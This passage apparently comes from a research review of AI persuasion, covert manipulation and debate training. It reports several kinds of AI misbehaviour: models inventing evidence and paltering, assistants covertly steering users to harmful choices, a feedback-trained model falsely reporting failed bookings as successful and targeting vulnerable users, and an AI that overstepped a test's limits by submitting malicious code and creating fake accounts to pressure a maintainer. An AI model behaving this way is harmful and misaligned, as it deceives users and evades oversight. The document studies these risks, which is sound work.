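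Imitation made no significant difference, but selection did. Selection is a form of best-of-N sampling in which the scoring model was trained on changes in real people's opinions. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. Selection raised the small open model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with little computing power could therefore build a persuader about as good as a leading company's model from the year before.

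Developers can also make a model more persuasive without aiming to. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The difference was as large as the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power, and it came from an update to a general-purpose chatbot. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. Barnes feared a similar effect from training on customer feedback, but nobody outside the company can say whether such feedback was the cause here.

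### What happened to accuracy

A model with web search rated 81% of the models' claims in 2025 as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
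| Selecting replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to concentrate on facts also made claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a persuader combining the most effective settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

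These results don't show that falsehoods persuade better, and the last row of the table suggests they don't, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model pressed for more facts may run out of reliable ones, so inaccuracy would be a by-product of making more claims. The test in the last row was weak, however, because the instruction to make things up changed accuracy so little. The model was already making inaccurate claims when told simply to use information.

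### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so these experiments can show whether individual claims were true but not whether people ended up closer to the truth. Conspiracy theories offer a better test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. In three of the four experiments, the model had explicit permission to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

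| Model | Change in belief when the model promoted the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory when promoting it about as much as it lowered belief when debunking it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok changed belief more when promoting the theory, while Gemini changed it more when debunking.

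In the first experiment, listeners rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's, said it gave them more new information, and showed a larger increase in trust in AI. This may be partly because the debunking model had to contradict something they already found somewhat plausible. Still, a company that tracked only user satisfaction would not notice that the model was misleading people.

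Truth had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. So promoting a theory persuaded many people that there might be something in it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon the theory.

The difference was bigger in what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by less than 9 points for Claude and Grok, which could have been chance, and by even less for Gemini. People may be more careful when their reputation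 is at stake. Nobody posted anything, so these results are evidence about intentions.

All participants started unsure, with ratings between 25 and 75. The study therefore doesn't show that a model could persuade a firm sceptic, and it may overstate how easily most people would change their minds.

### Undoing the damage

After measuring the effect of a conspiracy-promoting conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief in the conspiracy by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the study.

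In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory received the same treatment, and their new scepticism persisted. This suggests that they were not simply following whichever model spoke last.

These conditions were close to ideal for a correction, because it came immediately and the correcting model had the full transcript and the persuader's secret instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out that they were misled.

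### Telling the model to be accurate

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promotion fell by about two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. The share of false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 23% to 6%.

Part of the improvement came from refusals. In about 15% of conversations the model did not really argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it once it began setting out accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as without the instruction. Costello and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they did not preregister this experiment and compared it with separately recruited groups. But the drop is large, and it appears only when the model was told to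 argue for the theory.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any instruction to be accurate. When researchers told it to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but only one of the four in this experiment had done so.

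Even with the instruction, promotion raised belief by almost five points when nearly everything the model said was true, and this remaining effect is harder to deal with. In the second experiment, where the model was free to lie, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The model in the earlier drug example did the same when it gave the patient the six-in-ten figure and left out the liver damage. A fact-checker who checked such conversations claim by claim would find little to object to.

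### Persuasion without an opponent

The listeners in all these experiments heard only one side, like the judge in a consultancy. The results therefore don't refute the case for debate, but they show how much persuasion an opponent would have to counter. Without an opponent, a model can move people a long way towards a false belief and keep their trust, which fits what Khan and colleagues found with persuasive consultants.

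An experiment using questions with right and wrong answers comes closer to a supervisor's position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In one version, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always tried to talk the student out of the correct answer they were most confident in (95% on average).

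| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% gave up their answer | 21% gave up their answer |
| Students never learned the correct answers | 38% gave up their answer | 48% gave up their answer |

Without feedback, the students did not learn to distrust an assistant that had misled them four times in a row. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.) People who supervise a model that knows more than they do will often lack feedback too, because if they could easily look up the right answer, they would not need the model's help. When the students did get feedback, an assistant with a perfect record talked two-thirds of them out of something they were almost sure of, so a model that was honest until it had a reason not to be could do a lot of damage.

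Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that truth makes an assistant more persuasive. Where students got no feedback, the assistant persuaded them in 81% of the earlier conversations when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But this kind of advantage appeared only when people were initially very confident, and it disappeared when the assistant stated an answer without discussing it. Conversation may therefore help people recognise a true answer to some extent, which is mildly encouraging for debate, though in these conversations the assistants that told the truth also had a good record.

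In a private chat, only the listener can raise objections, and people seem less willing to do so with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people described an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Hackenburg's listeners did not know what they were talking to, so people might resist an openly labelled chatbot even less.

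These findings also matter for debate design. If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are accurate, a debater that can say more has an advantage whether or not it is right. This makes the strict word limits in Khan's and Google DeepMind's experiments look more important, and the tie between slowed models and coached debaters suggests that such limits also work with human listeners. Irving and colleagues' rule that refuting one point is enough would also help, if judges are willing to follow it after hearing 37 claims.

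Of these experiments, the corrective conversations in Costello's study come closest to adding an opponent, and they worked very well. But the correcting model was instructed to rebut false claims, and the persuader could not reply. When Carro and colleagues let both sides speak, people's answers became more accurate, but the improvement was much less complete.

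## Can a model influence users without their noticing?

In most of the experiments described so far, listeners could tell that their partner was arguing for something. A chatbot can also hide its aim, which could come about in several ways:

- An operator (whoever sets up the chatbot and writes its instructions) tells it to persuade people covertly.
- A developer trains a model on users' approval, and it learns to manipulate them although nobody asked it to.
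- A model working on some other task manipulates a person who is in its way.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns covert instructions. People often fail to notice a chatbot's hidden aim, but how much it influences them seems to depend on whether they came to the chatbot for advice on that subject.

### Eight weeks of covert political arguments

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

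1. A custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
2. An unmodified chatbot.
3. An unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely attitudes vary from person to person). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the covert effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point and the open effect to 21.

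Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to talk to a persuader, whereas chatbot users don't have to listen to an argument about economic policy. The small effect could mean that the topic rarely came up, or that the arguments did little when it did. Which explanation is right would matter to someone who talks politics with a chatbot every day, but it hardly matters for predicting an election, since the average effect already reflects how often people discuss policy with a chatbot.

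The gap may be a little wider because the open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade than the effects of arguments from the early weeks. But fading is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, because about 40% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments remained after a month.

### Hidden aims in shopping and personal advice

A smaller experiment found much larger effects. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make hypothetical decisions with help from GPT-4o. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

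Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a suspiciously cheap product that probably did not exist, one that cost more than the person's budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed that budget. The harmful ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, for which it would earn 100 points, compared with 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the good one. The third had the same hidden aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had information about the participant's personality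 traits.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
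| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral assistant. With either set of figures, the hidden aim alone added at least 26 percentage points to the rate of harmful switches.

Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not lead to more harmful switches, and in the financial decisions about twice as many people noticed something wrong when it had the list. An operator with no expertise in manipulation would therefore need only to give the assistant an instruction. The assistant with the list rarely lied outright. Sabour and colleagues classed 3.9% of its replies about financial decisions and 1.9% of those about emotional ones as using fabricated information. Its most common tactic was to make the user feel good.

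The figures for suspicion are probably too low, because the researchers did not ask participants whether the assistant had a hidden motive, and some may have suspected one without mentioning it. But most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, so any suspicion did little to lower their opinion of them.

Other research suggests that people are bad at noticing manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites work in which people detected few of the manipulative turns in a conversation and were less likely to comply when warned at the right moment.

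### Why the results differ so much

Sabour's percentages count people who switched options, so they are not directly comparable with Kalla's average shift in attitude. The ratings allow a fairer comparison. Participants who talked to a manipulative assistant rated the option it was pushing 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than did those who talked to a neutral assistant. This effect is about as large as that of Kalla's open conversation, or larger. Hiding the aim does not seem to weaken persuasion much when the whole conversation is about the decision.

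Sabour's participants had to discuss each decision for ten turns, while Kalla's chatbot had to wait for a chance to persuade. Kalla's chatbot also hid that it was trying to persuade anyone, which limits how hard it can push before the user becomes suspicious. Sabour's assistant only had to hide whose interests it served, because participants expected a recommendation.

The topics also differed. Kalla's chatbot always argued against the user's view on economic policy, a subject on which many people already have an opinion, perhaps tied to their party or their job. Nobody has a long-standing opinion about an unbranded fitness tracker, and Sabour and colleagues removed brand names so that familiarity would not influence the first ratings.

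Sabour's participants were choosing on behalf of an imaginary user and risked no money of their own, so they had little reason to read reviews or ask a friend. This probably inflates the result, although people also make small purchases without much checking. The experiment was also small, with about 39 people in each group. Participants made many switches to harmful financial options even after using the neutral assistant. Sabour and colleagues think this may reflect biases in the model.

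In the invented drug case, the patient is more like Sabour's participants than Kalla's. She has asked for help with a decision, she has no settled view of the drug, and she doesn't know who is paying for the advice. Unlike Sabour's participants, though, she would be risking damage to her liver, and a doctor would have to agree before she could take the drug.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

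Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that supplied ToMAP's training topics, and users did not know that a model had written them. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the AI comments were better than human ones at changing minds.

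According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, the researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made the experiment public on 26 April. Moderators and users objected that the researchers had hidden the automation, let the model adopt invented identities, and profiled people's demographics without their informed consent.

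Each objection concerns something the forum's users could not have discovered for themselves. They had no chance to refuse, and they could not check whether a commenter had really had the personal experience described. People can reasonably give extra weight to a stranger's experience if it is real. If a model has made it up, that habit misleads them, which makes this manipulation even if the rest of the argument is sound. Sabour and colleagues, by contrast, screened out people with mental or physical health conditions and told all participants the real purpose afterwards.

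One strength of the experiment as evidence is that people were using the forum as they normally would. But the setting was unusually favourable to persuasion, because people post on ChangeMyView to invite others to argue with them. Like Sabour's participants, they had asked for input on the question the model was trying to influence, so the result doesn't conflict with Kalla's.

### Training on users' approval

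Barnes worried in 2021 that a company could build a manipulative model by training it on customer feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation how this could happen. They took Llama 3 8B, which had already received safety training, and put it through a repeated cycle:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by other language models.
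2. The users give especially good replies a thumbs up and especially bad ones a thumbs down.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply that users approved of.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or suggest the trip was a bad idea anyway. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the bad consequences, much as the model in the drug case left out the liver damage.

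At first, all simulated users rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of users in the therapy-style conversations easy to exploit. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model does this because it gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart. Most users would give it a thumbs down for encouraging them, but it would lose the approval of the vulnerable 2% if it didn't encourage them. Telling the groups apart was fairly easy in the simulation, because the vulnerable users came with descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users would give less obvious clues, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations could collect more of them.

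Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. Adding safety examples throughout training hardly reduced the behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

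The study's obvious weakness is that all of its feedback came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of these users are unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

Later experiments with people partly support them. Training on the ratings that Costello and colleagues collected would have favoured the model that promoted conspiracy theories over the one that debunked them. In Sabour's experiment, the neutral assistant got the best ratings, but in the emotional decisions it beat the plain manipulative assistant by only 0.7 percentage points, so training on those ratings would do little to discourage manipulation. In the study by Wen and colleagues described earlier, human evaluators approved more wrong answers from a model after it had been trained on human approval.

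Approval can also be a poor guide because it comes too early. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked to models. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to vary how much relationship-seeking behavior they showed.

Over the month, people sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models, not the most extreme ones. Emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences could therefore select features that harm users in the long run. Because the researchers chose the models' behaviour, the trial shows what such training might reward, not what any company's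 training has produced.

### Manipulation as a means to a task

A model can also manipulate people to complete a task. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes these actions as unsanctioned and outside the scope of the test. According to the institute's October investigation, no harm resulted.

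The maintainer had the power to accept the code, but nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone or trained it on the maintainer's approval. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although its answers when asked separately often described attacking as harmful.

One incident doesn't show how well such attempts work, but experiments described by Gausen suggest that models can be good at the deception they require. In games with 16,000 people, models were better than humans at extracting secrets, even though players had an incentive not to reveal them to an AI. Gausen calls influence over people a weak link in other dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because a model that can't do something itself may be able to get a person to do it.

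### Is there any sign of it in the world?

Experiments can show that covert influence is possible, but not how much occurs. Tadepalli, writing two weeks after the November 2026 US midterm elections, looked for signs of AI persuasion in politics and on social media and found very little evidence that it worked.

Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won over many voters, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

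Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day, noting what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them despite being "pretty against AI". But in one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied, or two or three in every thousand of those targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is a high threshold, since conversations in the experiment with elite debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, but even the 1.7% who replied are a small audience.

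Foreign governments' influence operations have not done much better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads among real audiences. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants have agreed to pay attention, may not hold their views strongly, and treat the model as a trusted source. Simon also stresses limited reach and attention, and adds that these limits will hold back good uses of AI persuasion too. For example, a health service that wants to talk people out of smoking also has to get them to start the conversation.

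This is good evidence against the idea that AI is already swinging elections, but it has gaps. Election results don't show the separate effect of one kind of advertising, and Republicans might have lost more heavily without it. Advertisements and social media posts also differ from conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single static message in the large British study that Simon discusses. OpenAI can report only the operations it has caught, which may be the clumsier ones.

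AISI lists other reported uses, including recruitment by extremist groups and false identities for people seeking jobs at Western companies, but notes that such examples don't show how effective the influence is. Tadepalli's argument is explicitly limited to politics and social media, so it doesn't cover these uses or private advice about money, health or relationships.

### What outsiders can observe

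People who worry about covert influence reply that it would be hard to detect. Researchers can find a network of fake accounts because its posts are public, but only the user and the company see a private chat, and the user may not recognise the model's persuasion.

Influence is harder to detect when a chatbot remembers its users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that audits of chatbots' political answers typically ignore how the chatbot adapts to each person's earlier conversations. The researchers therefore recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterms. Each asked the same election questions from their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant. An auditor using a fresh account would have missed any difference that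 memory made.

Gausen notes that the effect of a persuasive argument depends on who reads it, what they already thought and how long they have been talking to the model. The model's answers alone don't show any of this, so AISI relies on randomised trials with people.

Covert influence is hard to observe, which is a reason to look harder but isn't evidence that it exists. For politics, Kalla's experiment answers much of the objection. It compared randomly assigned groups, a method that can detect an effect none of the participants noticed, and found a very small effect.

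However, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. The average would also shift by 0.034 standard deviations if 2% of users moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved. Nothing suggests that this happened with Kalla's chatbot, which had instructions to argue with everyone. But a model that had learned to pick out vulnerable users, as Williams's did, could produce this pattern and would look harmless in a study that reported only the average.

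A company could measure covert influence on purchases or health decisions by giving randomly chosen users different versions of its chatbot. If it did so without their consent, it would be open to the same objections as the Zurich researchers, but if it told users exactly what it was testing, the influence would no longer be covert. Sabour and colleagues dealt with this by presenting their experiment as a study of personalised AI assistance and explaining its real purpose at the end. This was fairly safe because nobody was actually buying the weight-loss medication.

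## Does debate training make a model better at manipulating users?

The dual-use argument depends on debate training making a model better at manipulating users, but no known study has tested this directly by having a debate-trained model talk to users without an opponent. Indirect evidence suggests that some of the skill would carry over to those conversations. But debate training would probably add less persuasive power than using a more capable base model or training specifically for persuasion.

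The argument assumes that some of what persuades a judge also persuades users. It also assumes that skill learned against an opponent is still useful without one, and that the trained model, or the method behind it, will be used on people who hear only one side.

### The reward and the instructions

Rewarding a model for a judge's approval can affect its behavior more than a developer's instructions do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic learned to quibble in the same way whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against the other debater's solution.

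The reward can also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore them and solve the problems properly, probably because that made winning easier. But when they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he invented arithmetic errors. Training did not correct this, and the judge kept believing him. Debate seems to discourage lies only when the judge can recognise them.

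### Rewarding persuasion instead of truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* compares the two rewards directly. The researchers left the model's weights alone and evolved the instructions that told it how to argue. They started with 35 instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. (The deception family included "You lie" and "You invent data".) The instructions then went through 20 generations of selection:

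1. Debaters following different instructions argue about QuALITY stories before a judge that cannot read them.
2. The less successful half of the instructions in each family drops out.
3. A language model writes new instructions inspired by the survivors.

In the persuasion version, an instruction succeeded when the debater following it won. In the truth version, two debaters argued for opposing answers but worked as a team, and they succeeded when the judge chose the correct answer. The debates were otherwise the same.

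The researchers then compared judge accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. Instructions selected for persuasion generalised better in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The difference was largest for the smallest model with three questions, where accuracy was 11.7 points lower on new questions after selection for truth and 2.3 points higher after selection for persuasion. With 100 questions, the three differences were only 0.6 to 3.2 points, and one favoured selection for truth.

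These results show that ways of arguing can carry over to new stories, but not that the skill carries over to a private chat. Every debate had an opponent, and the judge came from the same family of models as the debaters.

Selection for persuasion also did not consistently favour honest methods. In one run, logical instructions led most of the time, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. In the paper's examples, the later deceptive instructions tell the debater to claim unmatched expertise and the backing of most experts. An opponent can dispute such claims, but this judge could not check them.

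Even so, instructions that won more debates tended to lead the judge to more right answers, with a correlation of 0.89 in one experiment. The correlation is probably weaker among serious strategies, because that figure includes a family of deliberately bad instructions kept as a control. The researchers advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

### What works on both judges and users

Some habits that sway a model judge would have little effect on a person. Bob's block capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws might put a reader off, as might the bare repetition that swayed Moore's model listeners. Other habits probably work on both. For example, model judges tend to favour longer speeches, and people seem to change their minds more when they hear more claims.

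Sounding persuasive is also different from arguing well. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) scored 192 debates involving people and models on a British political topic. Crowd workers compared the debaters, and an automated system applied a formal theory of argument to decide who had won logically. Models dominated the crowd's ranking but did much worse under the formal rules, where people remained competitive. The gap was wider for models that could look up information or worked as a team of agents.

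The choice of judge therefore affects how much of the skill is useful to a manipulator. A judge that imitates human verdicts, as in Arnesen's experiment and the safety case, is more likely to reward whatever persuades people than one that applies formal rules, since those rules reward something that ordinary listeners often seem to miss.

It is less clear that manipulative tactics work better than ordinary argument. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) covers 480 debates between models, some with manipulative instructions and some without. The average shift in opinion differed by only 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and manipulation gave no consistent advantage. Sabour and colleagues found that a list of manipulation tactics did not help an assistant that already had a hidden aim. If such tactics add little, training for persuasion is less likely to teach them. But both experiments relied on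 instructions, and training may produce tactics that nobody would think to include in instructions.

### What the opponent changes

In a debate, an opponent can expose tricks that work on a listener who hears only one side. In the drug example, a debater that leaves out the placebo group gives its opponent an easy rebuttal. The debater may do better if it mentions the placebo group, so debate training could teach it to give fuller evidence.

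Arnesen and colleagues found some support for this. Their debater learned to quote far more of the story, while their consultant's use of quotations fell by 70%, a barely significant drop. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Alice did not learn to impersonate the judge when Bob was there to criticise, but still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Competition alone does not prevent deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. In the sales simulation, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. In the election simulation, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. A seller can beat a rival with a more attractive pitch even if nobody checks either pitch for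 errors, whereas a debater faces an opponent whose main job is to find them.

However, a model that learns to be careful under scrutiny may not stay careful when it expects none. Alice's instructions warned her that Bob would search her solution for errors or omissions. She could have learned to give sound evidence always, or only when she expects a challenge. Both habits would earn the same reward in training, but a user's chat would not normally contain such a warning.

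### Arguing with and without belief

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* is one of the few papers to compare the same models arguing with and without an opponent, though none had debate training. The researchers asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

The models persuaded the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, more often when they defended what they believed, both in debates and when they argued alone. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

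The researchers take the sincere debaters' advantage as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that insincere arguments may seem better because lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have agreed with the sincere debaters from the start. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. In any case, developers can't rely on a model to argue badly for something it doesn't believe.

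The models also often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as likely to disagree with the model, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models rarely switched without this description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more when they would face no opponent, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more when they would face one. So the prospect of an opponent did not reliably stop models from siding with the judge.

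### How easily the skill spreads

The skill of convincing a judge may generalize to new problems better than the skill of being right. The Google DeepMind researchers repeated part of their experiment with a fifth of the training problems. A model trained on correct answers earned much less reward on new problems than on familiar ones. The difference was much smaller for a model that only had to convince the judge.

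They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas different problems require different mathematics. They warn that even a few exploitable questions in training could therefore have outsized effects. People share many biases too, so a trick that works on one user may work on others. But the model in this comparison had no opponent and faced the same judge throughout, so the result shows only that tricks can carry over from one question to another, which is easier than carrying over from a model judge to a person.

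### Human debaters as a comparison

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters moved individual listeners' opinions by 8.3 points, while ordinary people moved them by 4.7. At first sight, this suggests that practice in arguing against opponents also makes people better at persuading individual listeners.

Selection could explain most of the difference between debaters and ordinary people. Before the main experiment, the researchers held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to continue. The 87 who took part had about three hours of practice conversations and were offered better pay and larger prizes than the first group of ordinary people. They moved opinions by 7.2 points. The debaters, who averaged almost nine years of competitive experience, moved opinions by 1.1 points more, but the two groups' confidence intervals overlap heavily,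 so the gap could be due to chance.

Elite debaters are also a selected group, since weaker ones don't reach international semi-finals and people who are already persuasive may be more likely to take up debating. The comparison therefore can't show how much training added to their persuasiveness, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect. Training might affect models differently, because a model can practise against the same judge many thousands of times, while a human debater meets a new panel at each tournament.

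### How the skill could reach users

Even if Google DeepMind's team discards Bob's speeches, about half of each training batch taught the shared model to play Bob. Users would be talking to a model trained to bluff as well as to solve problems.

The team's reason for using debate makes this more worrying. Their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains that cheating in one task can grow into a general habit. For instance, a coding agent rewarded for altering its tests might learn that the ends justify the means. The team hopes debate will catch such cheating before training reinforces it. But Bob was also rewarded for bluffing, so the same process could make the model more willing to bluff elsewhere. The team has not yet measured whether it does.

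A debating method can also reach the public without a debate-trained model. DeepDebater, a policy-debating system by Roush and colleagues from November 2025, uses the general-purpose model GPT-4.1-mini. Teams of AI agents plan a case, search more than three million pieces of evidence from school and college debates, and criticise each other's drafts. The system writes every speech in a two-team debate and can deliver them in a synthetic voice with an animated face. Generating the text for a whole debate costs one to three dollars.

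Five experienced coaches rated the quality of DeepDebater's arguments at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for arguments written by people, but they saw only three of each. The system won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, judged by a language model. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that expert judges' preferences may not predict what persuades ordinary people or has a lasting effect on their beliefs.

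They describe several ways in which people could misuse systems like theirs:

- An operator could combine the system with user profiles and repeated testing to find arguments that exploit each person's biases.
- Someone could flood online forums with rebuttals, and the quoted sources would make them look more trustworthy than they are.
- Scammers could use it to write persuasive scripts about investments or medical treatments, and add a synthetic voice.
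- Long conversations that adapt to the listener could undermine the consent of children and other vulnerable people.

DeepDebater's developers also warn that a system built to win may choose arguments that are strategically strong but poorly supported, such as claims that an unlikely disaster will follow, which elite human debaters use too. The system can cite real sources and still mislead. These are predictions, not reports of misuse, but the researchers have published the code, so others can adapt it. We can learn little from DeepDebater about the effects of debate *training*, however, because its skill comes from an existing model and the system around it.

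### Easier ways to make a persuasive model

Even if debate skills carry over, they may add little to what models can already do. General-purpose AI models beat the elite debaters without training for these conversations, using instructions anyone could write.

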